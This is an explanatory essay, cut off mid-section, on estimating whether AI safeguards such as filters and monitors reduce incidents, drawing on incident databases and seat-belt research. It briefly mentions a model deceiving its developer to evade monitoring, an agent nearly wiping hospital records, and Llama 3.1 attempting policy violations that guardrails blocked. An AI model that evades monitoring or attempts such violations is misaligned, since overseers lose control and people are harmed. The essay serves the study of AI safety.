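# Do deployed AI safeguards reduce incidents? Estimating the effect when adoption follows capability and risk

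## What it means for a safeguard to reduce incidents

AI developers add protective measures to their systems, and governments increasingly require them to. Filters screen what users type and what models answer, monitors flag suspicious accounts, and laws oblige companies to report serious failures. It is hard to tell whether these measures reduce the number of people harmed, because hardly anyone adopts them at random. Developers add them when a system becomes more capable, when more people use it or when something has gone wrong, which is also when we would expect more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses among the key challenges for policymakers.

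Suppose a developer replaces the model behind its chatbot with a stronger one and, on the same day, turns on a new filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A public database records 10 incidents involving the chatbot in the year before these changes and 20 in the year after. A journalist concludes that the filter failed. The developer replies that far more people use the chatbot now, and that there would have been 40 incidents without the filter.

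Neither side has shown anything yet. To decide between them, we would need to know how many conversations took place each year, what share of the harmful ones were recorded in the database, and how the stronger model would have behaved over the same twelve months without the filter. Better data could supply the first two, but no data could supply the third, because the filter was on that year.

### Incidents, exposure and reporting

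A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce harm from a deployed AI system. Safeguards include filters, monitors, human approval of an AI agent's actions, access limits such as identity checks on customers, and legal duties. Capability means what a system can do and how well. A more capable system can cause harm that a weaker one could not, so developers give it more safeguards.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though definitions differ on whether near-harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on press reports, includes near-harm events. The EU AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly requires harm too, but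 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

Whether a safeguard reduces incidents can depend on how an incident is defined. Suppose a monitor stops an AI agent seconds before it wipes a hospital's records. Under the EU wording, the monitor has prevented an incident. In a database that accepts near misses, the event still counts as an incident, and the monitor has probably made it better documented. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open how to count a fault that recurs. If one model gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, that may be one incident or 1,000. Either count has to match the measure of use it is divided by, so dividing by conversations makes little sense if 1,000 bad conversations count as one incident.

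Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, measured in sessions for a chatbot, miles for a self-driving car, or hours of work for an agent. Good figures are rare, though California has records of autonomous miles for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses as a substitute the stars that users gave eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted with a half-life of two years to approximate how much of the software was still around. Even a good total doesn't show the mix of uses. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex surroundings, as well as more miles or more users, give a system more chances to fail.

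A recorded incident is one that somebody noticed and entered in a database or report, and the reporting rate is the share of all incidents that are recorded. This rate is seldom known and never the same for every kind of incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single reportable event. Recording also takes time. The average delay was 170 days among the 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues examined, so incidents from before a safeguard's launch can still be recorded months after it.

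These quantities fit together in an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting rate

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw incident count mixes how likely people are to report incidents, how much the system is used and how often use causes harm. This is a matter of arithmetic, so it holds whatever the safeguard does. The invented chatbot's count could have risen from 10 to 20 in at least four different ways.

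| | Sessions | Incidents per million sessions | Incidents | Reporting rate | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the filter | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use quadruples, risk per session halves | 4 million | 50 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use and reporting double, risk per session halves | 2 million | 50 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Reporting quadruples, risk per session halves | 1 million | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
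| Risk per session doubles | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

A reader who has only the last column cannot tell whether harm halved or doubled in a given year. The row in which reporting quadruples is extreme, but safeguards often increase reporting because many of them are also detectors. A misuse monitor, for example, finds cases that used to go unnoticed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that the number of accounts a company reports banning reflects what it has invested in finding abusers.

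Published interpretations of incident counts do not always distinguish the effect of safeguards on incidents per use from their effect on total harm. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider deployment and use, and in the same sentence takes it as a sign that current prevention may be falling short. If wider use explains the surge, the count is not evidence that safeguards have stopped reducing incidents per use, but it may still be evidence that they have not kept total harm down.

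Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the factors in a real case. They ask in how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them. No source counts such conversations, so they build an estimate. They start from OpenAI's statement that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, extend that share to US users of all chatbots, and apply the proportion of undesired answers that OpenAI published for its own models. Conversations of this kind come out at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Those that went badly rise from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. (Matching entries in the AI Incident Database went from two to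 twelve, some of them general warnings or safety tests.)

The estimate is less certain than it looks. Both series use the same count of conversations, so the fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models. OpenAI graded about 60% of answers as undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures, their simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to growing use with falling harm per use and 9.8% to growth in both, and left 31.6% unclassified.

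Mengesha and colleagues call a falling rate of harm "mitigating" and read it as a hint that existing safeguards are working. But the grades changed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and again when OpenAI updated GPT-5, so a new model and new safety work arrived together. Even if the fall is real, we can't tell from it which of the two caused it.

### The effect of a safeguard

The effect of a safeguard is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same systems over the same period without it. Suppose an old chatbot caused 100 incidents per million sessions, the new one with its filter causes 120, and the new one without the filter would have caused 150. The filter prevents 30 incidents per million sessions, the difference between 150 and 120, even though the rate has risen by 20 since the old chatbot. The rate of 150 can't be read from any log, and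 how far it can differ from the old rate depends on how quickly capability and use grow.

A safeguard can also change exposure, meaning how much people use the system. Customers may leave if a filter refuses harmless requests, but a million pupils may start using a chatbot if the filter makes it acceptable to schools. A filter can therefore lower the risk of each session and still raise the yearly number of incidents.

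People who ask whether a filter reduced incidents may have different totals in mind. A developer often wants to know how many fewer incidents its own chatbot causes because of the filter. A government cares more about overall harm, so it must account for displacement, the movement of harmful activity to a system or site that the safeguard does not cover. If the filter turns away 100 fraudsters a month and 60 of them get the same help from an unfiltered model, the filter prevents 100 incidents a month on the chatbot but only 40 overall.

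It is uncertain how much displacement to expect, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives reasons to expect a lot. Some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can strip safeguards cheaply once they have a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and some countries will probably stay permissive even if others require safeguards. People can also adapt without switching systems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on the use and detection of AI in scholarly publishing, concludes that defences rarely remove a risk without changing where it appears, and that skilled users may adapt while ordinary users continue to face false alarms.

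A theoretical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) implies the opposite for at least some offenders. It divides the people who misuse an openly released model into sophisticated ones, who can remove its default safeguards, and opportunistic ones, some of whom the safeguards deter. Releasing the model with removable safeguards is then better than releasing it without them if the deterred misuse, plus any advantage in avoiding irreversible harm, outweighs the hindrance to defenders and the benefits forgone. The comparison therefore depends on how many offenders are opportunistic, which has to be determined by observation.

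A developer that already runs one safeguard needs to know what a second would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "defence-in-depth", which means layering independent safeguards so that others remain if one fails. Suppose a filter stops 80 of every 100 harmful requests, and a new monitor, tested by itself, also stops 80. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the filter's, it will stop 16 of the 20 requests that get past the filter. If both miss the same cleverly worded requests, it will stop none of them. Testing the monitor on an unprotected model would give 80 in either case, which is correct for a developer with no filter but greatly overstates what the monitor would add for a developer that already has one.

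### Why safeguards and incidents rise together

Economists call the adoption of a measure endogenous when it is linked to other causes of the outcome, which biases a simple comparison. Confounding is the form of endogeneity that arises from a common cause. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of protections, its AI Safety Level 3 standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its most recent model until then, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required these protections, and that the company prepared them because it expected future models to be more likely to require them. Growing capability therefore led to the protections and also gave reason to expect more harm. A comparison of incidents under the two models would reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of the protections.

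Anthropic launched Opus 4 under the higher standard as a precaution, though it had not established that the model needed it, and kept open the option of removing the protections later. It based the decision on the model's expected capability, not on a rise in incidents. Several other developers' decisions look similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Many companies' safety frameworks require specific safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability.

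Capability may not be the strongest common cause. CSET finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability, since many recorded harms involve single-purpose systems. Growth in use may be the bigger confounder. But CSET's finding comes from incident reports, and without figures on how much single-purpose systems are used, it is hard to say how risky they are per use.

Reverse causality is a form of endogeneity in which incidents, or the expectation of them, prompt the adoption of safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a process that produces it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and this one relies on the developer to keep estimating the risk of misuse and to correct the deployment within about a month when the estimate climbs towards a threshold. A plot of the strictness of that developer's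 safeguards against the estimated risk could well show the strictest measures around the most dangerous months, because the rising risk prompted them. If the corrections worked perfectly, risk would hardly move, and the plot would show no relation between safeguards and risk.

### Where the differences in safeguards come from

Estimating a safeguard's effect requires cases with it and cases without it, and the kinds of evidence differ mainly in who or what decided which cases got it. In incident records alone, developers and governments decided, often for reasons that the records do not contain. A randomised experiment assigns the safeguard at random, so the groups differ in capability, use and reporting only by chance. Comparisons across models and organisations rely on some developers adopting safeguards that others do not, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that the two groups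 of developers are otherwise alike.

Before-and-after studies use the period before adoption to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. This estimate can be wrong if something else changed at about the same time. A comparison group helps if it went through those other changes without getting the safeguard. Researchers who use instrumental variables look for an outside factor that changed adoption and could have affected incidents only through adoption. Researchers who use narrative methods read documents to learn why each decision-maker acted, and keep only the decisions that had nothing to do with current risk, such as adding a filter as part of a long-planned software update.

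## Why effective safeguards can look harmful

Capability and past incidents both influence who adopts safeguards, and a little algebra shows how misleading a simple comparison can be as a result. Suppose an analyst has a table that gives a safeguard strictness score and last year's number of incidents for each of several hundred AI systems. The analyst plots incidents against strictness and fits a straight line. The illustrative figures in the models that follow keep the arithmetic simple and do not estimate the effect of any real safeguard.

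### Confounding by capability

Suppose two equations describe the systems:

y = −0.4s + 1.0c

s = 0.8c + z

Here y is the natural logarithm of the number of incidents, s is the strictness of the safeguards and c is capability, each measured from its average. Because y is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the number of incidents. If capability stays the same, one more unit of strictness multiplies incidents by e^−0.4, or 0.67, so the true effect is a 33% cut. One more unit of capability multiplies incidents by about 2.7.

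The second equation describes adoption. Developers add 0.8 units of safeguards for each extra unit of capability, and z stands for every other influence on adoption, such as the date of a planned software update. Suppose capability has a variance of 1, z has a variance of 0.2, and the two are unrelated.

The slope of the analyst's line is the covariance of s and y divided by the variance of s. It comes out in three steps:

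variance of s = 0.8² × 1 + 0.2 = 0.84

covariance of s and c = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

slope = −0.4 + 1.0 × (0.8 / 0.84) = −0.4 + 0.952 = +0.552

A slope of +0.552 means incidents are 1.74 (e^0.552) times as frequent for each extra unit of safeguards, so a measure that cuts incidents by 33% appears to raise them by 74%.

The error arises because safeguards vary with both capability and z. When capability rises by one unit, safeguards rise by 0.8. Log incidents rise by 0.68, because capability adds 1.0 and the added safeguards prevent 0.32. This gives a slope of 0.85 per unit of safeguards. When z rises by one unit, log incidents fall by 0.4, a slope of −0.4 per unit of safeguards. The fitted line averages the two slopes, weighted by how much of the variation in safeguards each source produces. Capability produces about three quarters of that variation.

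More data of the same kind, even from a million systems, would only narrow the margin of error around the slope of +0.55. The slope would turn negative only if z varied nearly seven times as much as it does here. The instrumental variables method isolates the differences in adoption that come from z.

### An imperfect capability score

Comparing systems of equal capability would solve this problem if the analyst knew capability, c, exactly. With c in the regression, the remaining differences in safeguards would come only from z, and the estimate would equal the true effect, −0.4. In practice the analyst has something like a benchmark score, which measures capability with error.

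Let the score equal c plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. Its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real capability, is then 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Systems with the same score still differ in capability, with a variance of 0.2 where it used to be 1. Among them, the more capable still receive more safeguards and still cause more incidents. The bias is now

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.328 = 0.488

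and the estimate is −0.4 + 0.488 = +0.088. The safeguard still appears to raise incidents, by 9%.

| Reliability of the capability score | Estimated slope | Apparent effect on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No score used | +0.55 | 74% rise |
| 0.5 | +0.37 | 45% rise |
| 0.8 | +0.09 | 9% rise |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 9% cut |
| 0.95 | −0.23 | 20% cut |
| 1 (capability known exactly) | −0.40 | 33% cut |

Controlling for the score with a reliability of 0.8 removes 80% of the variance in capability but only about half of the bias. The bias falls less because controlling for the score also removes much of the variation in safeguards, including the part caused by developers reacting to capability. The remaining variation in capability therefore still has a large influence on the estimate. In this example, the estimated effect of safeguards has the wrong sign unless reliability exceeds about 0.85.

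Real scores may be worse measures of capability than the scores with random error assumed here. A developer may tighten its safeguards because internal tests suggest that a model could help with biological weapons, while the analyst has only a public score for mathematics and coding. Two models with the same public score can then differ in the ability that prompted the safeguards.

### When incidents prompt safeguards

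Reverse causality produces a similar bias even if capability never changes. Suppose that

y = −0.4s + u

s = 0.5y + v

The safeguard has the same true effect as before, but developers now add half a unit of safeguards for each one-unit rise in log incidents. The term u captures everything else that affects incidents, such as a newly discovered way around a model's refusals, and v captures everything else that affects adoption. The two terms are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

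Each equation contains the other's result, so we have to solve them together. Substituting the second into the first gives 1.2y = u − 0.4v, and substituting the first into the second gives 1.2s = 0.5u + v. The factor of 1.2 cancels when we divide the covariance of s and y by the variance of s:

slope = (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.1 / 1.25 = +0.08

An effective safeguard again appears slightly harmful. The 0.5 in the numerator comes from incidents that led developers to act, and the −0.4 comes from safeguards that prevented incidents. With equal variances, the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the developers' response is stronger than the safeguard's effect.

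The slope also depends on how much u varied during the period studied. If u has a variance of 2, because new attacks keep appearing, the slope is +0.40. If the variance is 0.5, the slope is −0.13. Two analysts could study the same safeguard in different years and reach opposite conclusions, even though its effect had not changed.

Counting only the incidents that come after adoption helps if the problem that prompted the safeguard has already passed, but not if the problem continues or the developer acted on a forecast. Anthropic acted on a forecast when it protected Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed the protection. When the expected danger follows the safeguard, the order of the dates suggests that the safeguard caused the danger.

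In US traffic records, the relationship between seat belt use and deaths changes sign depending on how states are compared. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied belt use and deaths among car occupants across US states from 1983 to 1997. When they compared states with one another, 1% more belt use went with about 0.11% more occupant deaths per mile driven, even after they adjusted for income, traffic density, speed limits and many other factors. When they removed lasting differences between states by comparing each state with itself over time, 1% more belt use went with 0.05% fewer deaths. When they used only the differences in belt use that seat belt laws explained, it went with 0.13% fewer.

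Both kinds of endogeneity could bias the first figure. People on dangerous roads are more likely to buckle up and more likely to crash. A state where deaths are rising may also pay for a campaign to promote belts, and comparing each state with itself over time does not remove that problem. Errors in the surveys of belt use separately bias the estimate towards zero. The third figure avoids these biases only if the states did not time their laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav defend that assumption with evidence that the timing depended mostly on legislative politics.

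### Safeguards that find more incidents

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the true number of incidents. If the analyst only has recorded incidents, a monitor that also raises the reporting rate adds a further bias. If the monitor cuts incidents by 33% but raises the share of incidents reported from 20% to 30%, the recorded count hardly changes and the monitor appears to have no effect.

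The monitor changes which incidents people notice, so comparing recorded incidents would be misleading even if the analyst knew capability perfectly or assigned the monitor at random. The analyst needs to count incidents the same way with and without the monitor, for example by auditing a fixed number of randomly chosen sessions from each group.

The estimated effect of a safeguard also depends on whether near misses count as incidents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the violations that AI agents attempt from those they complete. In one set of tests, Llama 3.1, now an old model, attempted violations at a rate of 82% but completed them at a rate of 41%, because external guardrails blocked the rest. If the model would have tried just as often without the guardrails and succeeded every time, then the guardrails halved completed violations,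 but a study that counted attempts would find no effect.

Both counts are valid. Completed violations are closer to harm, while attempts indicate what would happen if the guardrails failed, which is the paper's main concern. But it would be a mistake to compare completed violations before a guardrail is introduced with blocked and completed violations afterward. This could easily happen if the guardrail creates the log.

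### Riskier behaviour behind a safeguard

People sometimes respond to protection by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation or offsetting behaviour. Unlike confounding, this is part of the safeguard's effect. If a company gives its AI agent riskier work because it has a filter, the resulting incidents would not have happened without the filter, so an estimate of total harm has to include them.

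Most of the evidence concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer would drive less carefully. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, he found some evidence that fewer drivers died, but more pedestrians and cyclists did, and total deaths did not change. The result he stated most confidently was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", in a sentence reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The abstract of his 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, is milder and describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver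 risk-taking".

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes a driver who wants to arrive quickly but also to avoid injury. An airbag makes injury less likely at any given speed, so driving faster adds less risk than it did without one. The driver can stay at the old speed and take the whole benefit as safety, speed up until the risk is back where it was, or do something in between. The driver could even end up at greater risk than before. Theory allows all of these outcomes, so observation is needed to find out which one occurs.

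Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's finding. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called the conclusions unwarranted and cited data Peltzman had not considered. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), however, estimated in *Buckle up or slow down?* that offsetting was large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise.

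Pedestrians and cyclists provide a more direct test. A seat belt can't protect them, so if belts make people drive worse, their deaths should rise. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. They found that laws allowing the police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths, and mostly found no effect on people outside the car. But when they gave populous states more weight, they found that a switch to the stricter kind of law was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions of the analysis.

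The evidence on seat belts is hard to reconcile with full offsetting but consistent with partial offsetting. According to Chicago Booth's account, belts saved lives, but more reckless driving cancelled part of the gain. The account also says that Peltzman accepted later criticism of how he had used his data.

Confounding is easily mistaken for risk compensation. Some earlier researchers found more traffic deaths in places with more seat belt use, and took this as support for Peltzman's theory that drivers take more risks when they feel safer. Cohen and Einav think the likely reason is that dangerous conditions lead people to wear belts. Someone studying AI incidents could make the same mistake if they found more incidents among heavily safeguarded systems and concluded that safeguards make users careless.

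In AI, either users or developers may respond to a safeguard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the seat belt argument to AI, warning that operators can use safety technology to take more risk, up to the level they were already willing to tolerate. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Such a developer can use better safety technology to release the same model with less risk or a more useful one with the same risk, a choice much like the driver's. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of competition in which deployed systems can end up as risky as before even when a cheap safety breakthrough reaches every company.

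Suppose that, in the earlier equations, a unit of safeguards leads the developer to release a model that is 0.3 units more capable. The safeguard directly lowers log incidents by 0.4, but the more capable model raises them by 0.3, so the total effect is −0.1. Incidents fall by 10%, compared with 33% if capability had stayed the same. If the developer released a model 0.5 units more capable, incidents would rise by about 11%, and the safeguard would actually be harmful on balance.

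The more caution was holding a developer back, the larger its response is likely to be. A company that has finished a powerful model and is waiting for adequate protections can release it sooner once it has a good filter, but a filter wouldn't speed up releases at a company that already releases everything it can build.

Better safety also may not lead to faster development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that risk a disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of what is safe. A disaster would end both firms' profits. In the model, faster progress in safety favours "pacing", in which the firms hold back, over racing, plausibly because they lose less by waiting when safety catches up quickly. None of these works measures how real AI developers respond, so the size of risk compensation in AI, and even its direction among developers, remains unknown.

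### Controlling for something the safeguard changed

Capability affects both the adoption of safeguards and the number of incidents, which is a reason to control for it. But if a safeguard leads the developer to release a stronger model, the released model's capability is partly a result of the safeguard. Capability is then what econometricians call a bad control, and controlling for it can bias the estimate of the safeguard's effect.

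To see what goes wrong, suppose that developers get the safeguard by lottery, so there is no confounding at all. Each unit of safeguards raises the capability of the released model by 0.3, as before. Developers also differ in boldness, q, which the analyst can't observe. Bold developers release more capable models and also test them less, which causes further incidents. With m for the capability of the released model, the equations are

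m = 0.3s + q

y = −0.4s + 1.0m + 1.0q

A plain comparison of developers with and without the safeguard gives the correct total effect, −0.1, a cut of 10%. If the analyst adds m as a control, the second equation becomes y = −0.7s + 2.0m, because q equals m − 0.3s. The estimated effect is then −0.7, a cut of 50%. This is larger than both the total effect and the 33% cut that the safeguard would achieve if the developer released the same model regardless.

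Comparing developers that released equally capable models can make a safeguard look better than it is, because the developers differ in their willingness to take risks. If only one of two such developers had the safeguard, the safeguard partly explains why that developer was willing to release its model. The other released an equally capable model without it, so that developer must be more willing to take risks, and the extra incidents this causes are wrongly attributed to the missing safeguard. A measure of capability from before the developer considered the safeguard avoids this problem, but such a measure is hard to find if the company planned the model and its protections together.

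Studying only the cases that went wrong creates a related bias. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, criticise research that relies on police reports of crashes. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it, and crash reports cover only the second. Suppose a seat belt halves the risk of death in a crash from 2% to 1%, but belted drivers take more risks and crash 150 times per million trips instead of 100. Deaths fall from 2 to 1.5 per million trips, a cut of 25%, but an estimate based only on crash reports would be 50%.

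The same habit can make a good AI safeguard look bad. Suppose a chatbot has 90 mild incidents and 10 severe ones a year, and a new filter prevents 80 of the mild ones and 5 of the severe ones. Severe incidents have halved, but their share of all incidents has risen from 10% to 33%. An analyst who used only the incident reports to check whether incidents were less serious with the filter would conclude that it had made things worse.

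Maheshri and Winston go further and reject the argument that crash studies are still useful for engineering. That seems too strong for a narrow question, such as which of two belts holds a body better at a given speed, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to know how many deaths a belt prevents.

### When the bias favours the safeguard

The bias can also make a weak or useless safeguard look effective if the people who adopt it would have had fewer incidents anyway.

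Winston and colleagues found that, among 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to get cars with airbags and antilock brakes. A simple comparison would therefore have counted some of the benefits of careful driving as benefits of the devices. After modelling who acquired the devices, the researchers found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving faster.

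The evidence for that last step is weak. Before weighting, the sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real reduction in injuries. Airbags can't prevent collisions, so if drivers with airbags drove faster, we would expect them to have more collisions, but the study found no significant increase. The finding about who bought the devices does not depend on how we interpret these results.

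The AI equivalent is a developer that adopts a filter early because it is careful about everything. To see how much this could matter, we can replace capability in the first model with carefulness, k, which has a variance of 1. Each unit of k lowers log incidents by 1.0 and adds 0.8 units of safeguards. The bias is the same size as before with the opposite sign, so the estimate is −0.4 − 0.95 = −1.35. A true cut of 33% looks like a cut of 74%, and a safeguard that did nothing would appear to cut incidents by 61%.

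Competition may strengthen this link between safeguards and general care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more right away and moved participants forward faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. If companies behave like the participants, those behind may drop filters and cut back on testing at the same time, which would make the leaders' filters look more effective than they are.

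*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivalry between states and suggests that this need not always happen. In the model, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable.

Capability and carefulness may well both influence adoption, and correcting for only one of them can then make the estimate worse. Suppose capability raises incidents and carefulness lowers them, with the strengths used above, and each adds 0.8 to safeguards. The two biases cancel, and a plain comparison gives the correct answer of −0.4 by luck. If the analyst then controls for a perfect measure of capability, only the bias from carefulness remains, and the estimate moves from −0.4 to −1.35.

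## What incident records can and cannot show

Most published counts of AI incidents come from databases that collect news coverage. Self-driving cars are an exception, because some governments require companies to report crashes. Any study that uses incidents to test whether safeguards work has to start with one of these records, and their totals can differ by more than a factor of ten.

### How events enter the records

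In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because the aviation and nuclear power industries systematically recorded their failures while AI companies kept repeating theirs. Contributors submit events, and editors decide which to admit. By October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents. An event has to interest a journalist or a volunteer to get in, so Abraham and colleagues warn that the database has too few minor events and too many famous ones. Failures inside businesses may never reach it because firms want to protect their reputations.

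The OECD runs a monitor that also gathers media accounts but includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. The monitor recorded about 20 events a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and 844 in its peak month in early 2024, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025).

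Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts far fewer incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites its totals of 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD monitor recorded more events in one month than the AI Index counted in those three years. Neither total is wrong, but a figure such as "362 AI incidents in 2025" is hard to interpret without the rules for what counts as an incident.

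California, by contrast, requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles once a year, with penalties for failing to do so. The record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, but it is limited to one state and to collisions. A driverless car that blocked a fire engine without touching it might make the news but would be missing from the collision reports.

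### Two readings of the rising counts

CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* takes the surge in recorded incidents as a sign that current approaches are not preventing enough harm. Williams and Scurrell see a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the ability to assure safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on insuring AI, compares incidents with usage and reaches a more favourable conclusion.

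The paper builds an incident index and a usage index. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures. The company figures include accounts banned, content removed and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The usage index averages monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (small chunks of text) processed by models, and business spending on access to models, which gets double weight. The researchers put the series on a common scale by dividing each by its 2023 value, where it has one.

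By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage were about 20% of their 2023 level. The researchers repeated the calculation with one or two series left out, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

That test shows that no single series produces the decline, but the series could still measure the wrong things. The number of bans rises when a company gets better at catching abusers, so the researchers think the true decline is larger than the one they find. The usage index creates a bias in the other direction, because it can rise much faster than the number of chances to do harm. Newer models process many more tokens because they reason at length before answering, and Google now runs AI on ordinary searches.

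The combined indices imply that incidents relative to usage fell by an average of 56% a year, but the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. OpenAI's better detection may hide some real improvement, but the difference also suggests that much of the larger decline comes from comparing incidents of one kind with usage of another.

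The paper has three annual data points, which it describes as too noisy for strong conclusions, and it suggests that part of the decline in incidents may come from users learning where AI works reliably. A falling rate is also less reassuring if each incident does more damage, and the paper reports that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. In 2022 a typical story was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, whereas by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

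CSET's reading and the insurance paper's are compatible, because total harm can grow while harm per use falls. Neither establishes what effect safeguards had, because the 2025 incident index of 3.77 is consistent with a large effect or none. If the index would have reached 15 without the safeguards added since 2023, those safeguards prevented about three quarters of that year's incidents. But if users' experience alone would have held the index to 3.77, the new safeguards prevented none.

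Overall counts also include many incidents that a given safeguard could not have prevented. CSET distinguishes six mechanisms of harm, including AI failures, misuse and "harm by design", in which someone builds a system for a harmful purpose. A chatbot filter cannot prevent harm from a surveillance system that works as its owner intended. If only a fifth of recorded incidents were the kind the filter could prevent, halving them would lower the total by 10%, which is easy to miss when the total grows by about 55% a year.

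### Correcting for delay, exposure and publicity

Abraham and colleagues borrow their methods from public health, where officials also learn of only some cases, often late. They apply three corrections to entries from the AI Incident Database.

The first correction is for reporting delay. They use past incidents to estimate how long reports take to appear, then scale up the counts for the most recent months. If 40% of incidents usually surface within a month and four were recorded last month, they estimate that about ten happened. For deepfakes, they limit the corrected count to five times the recorded one, because a month with almost no reports could otherwise produce an absurd estimate.

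The second correction adjusts for exposure, using California's mileage for cars and GitHub stars for deepfakes. Stars indicate how available the software is but not how many deepfakes people make.

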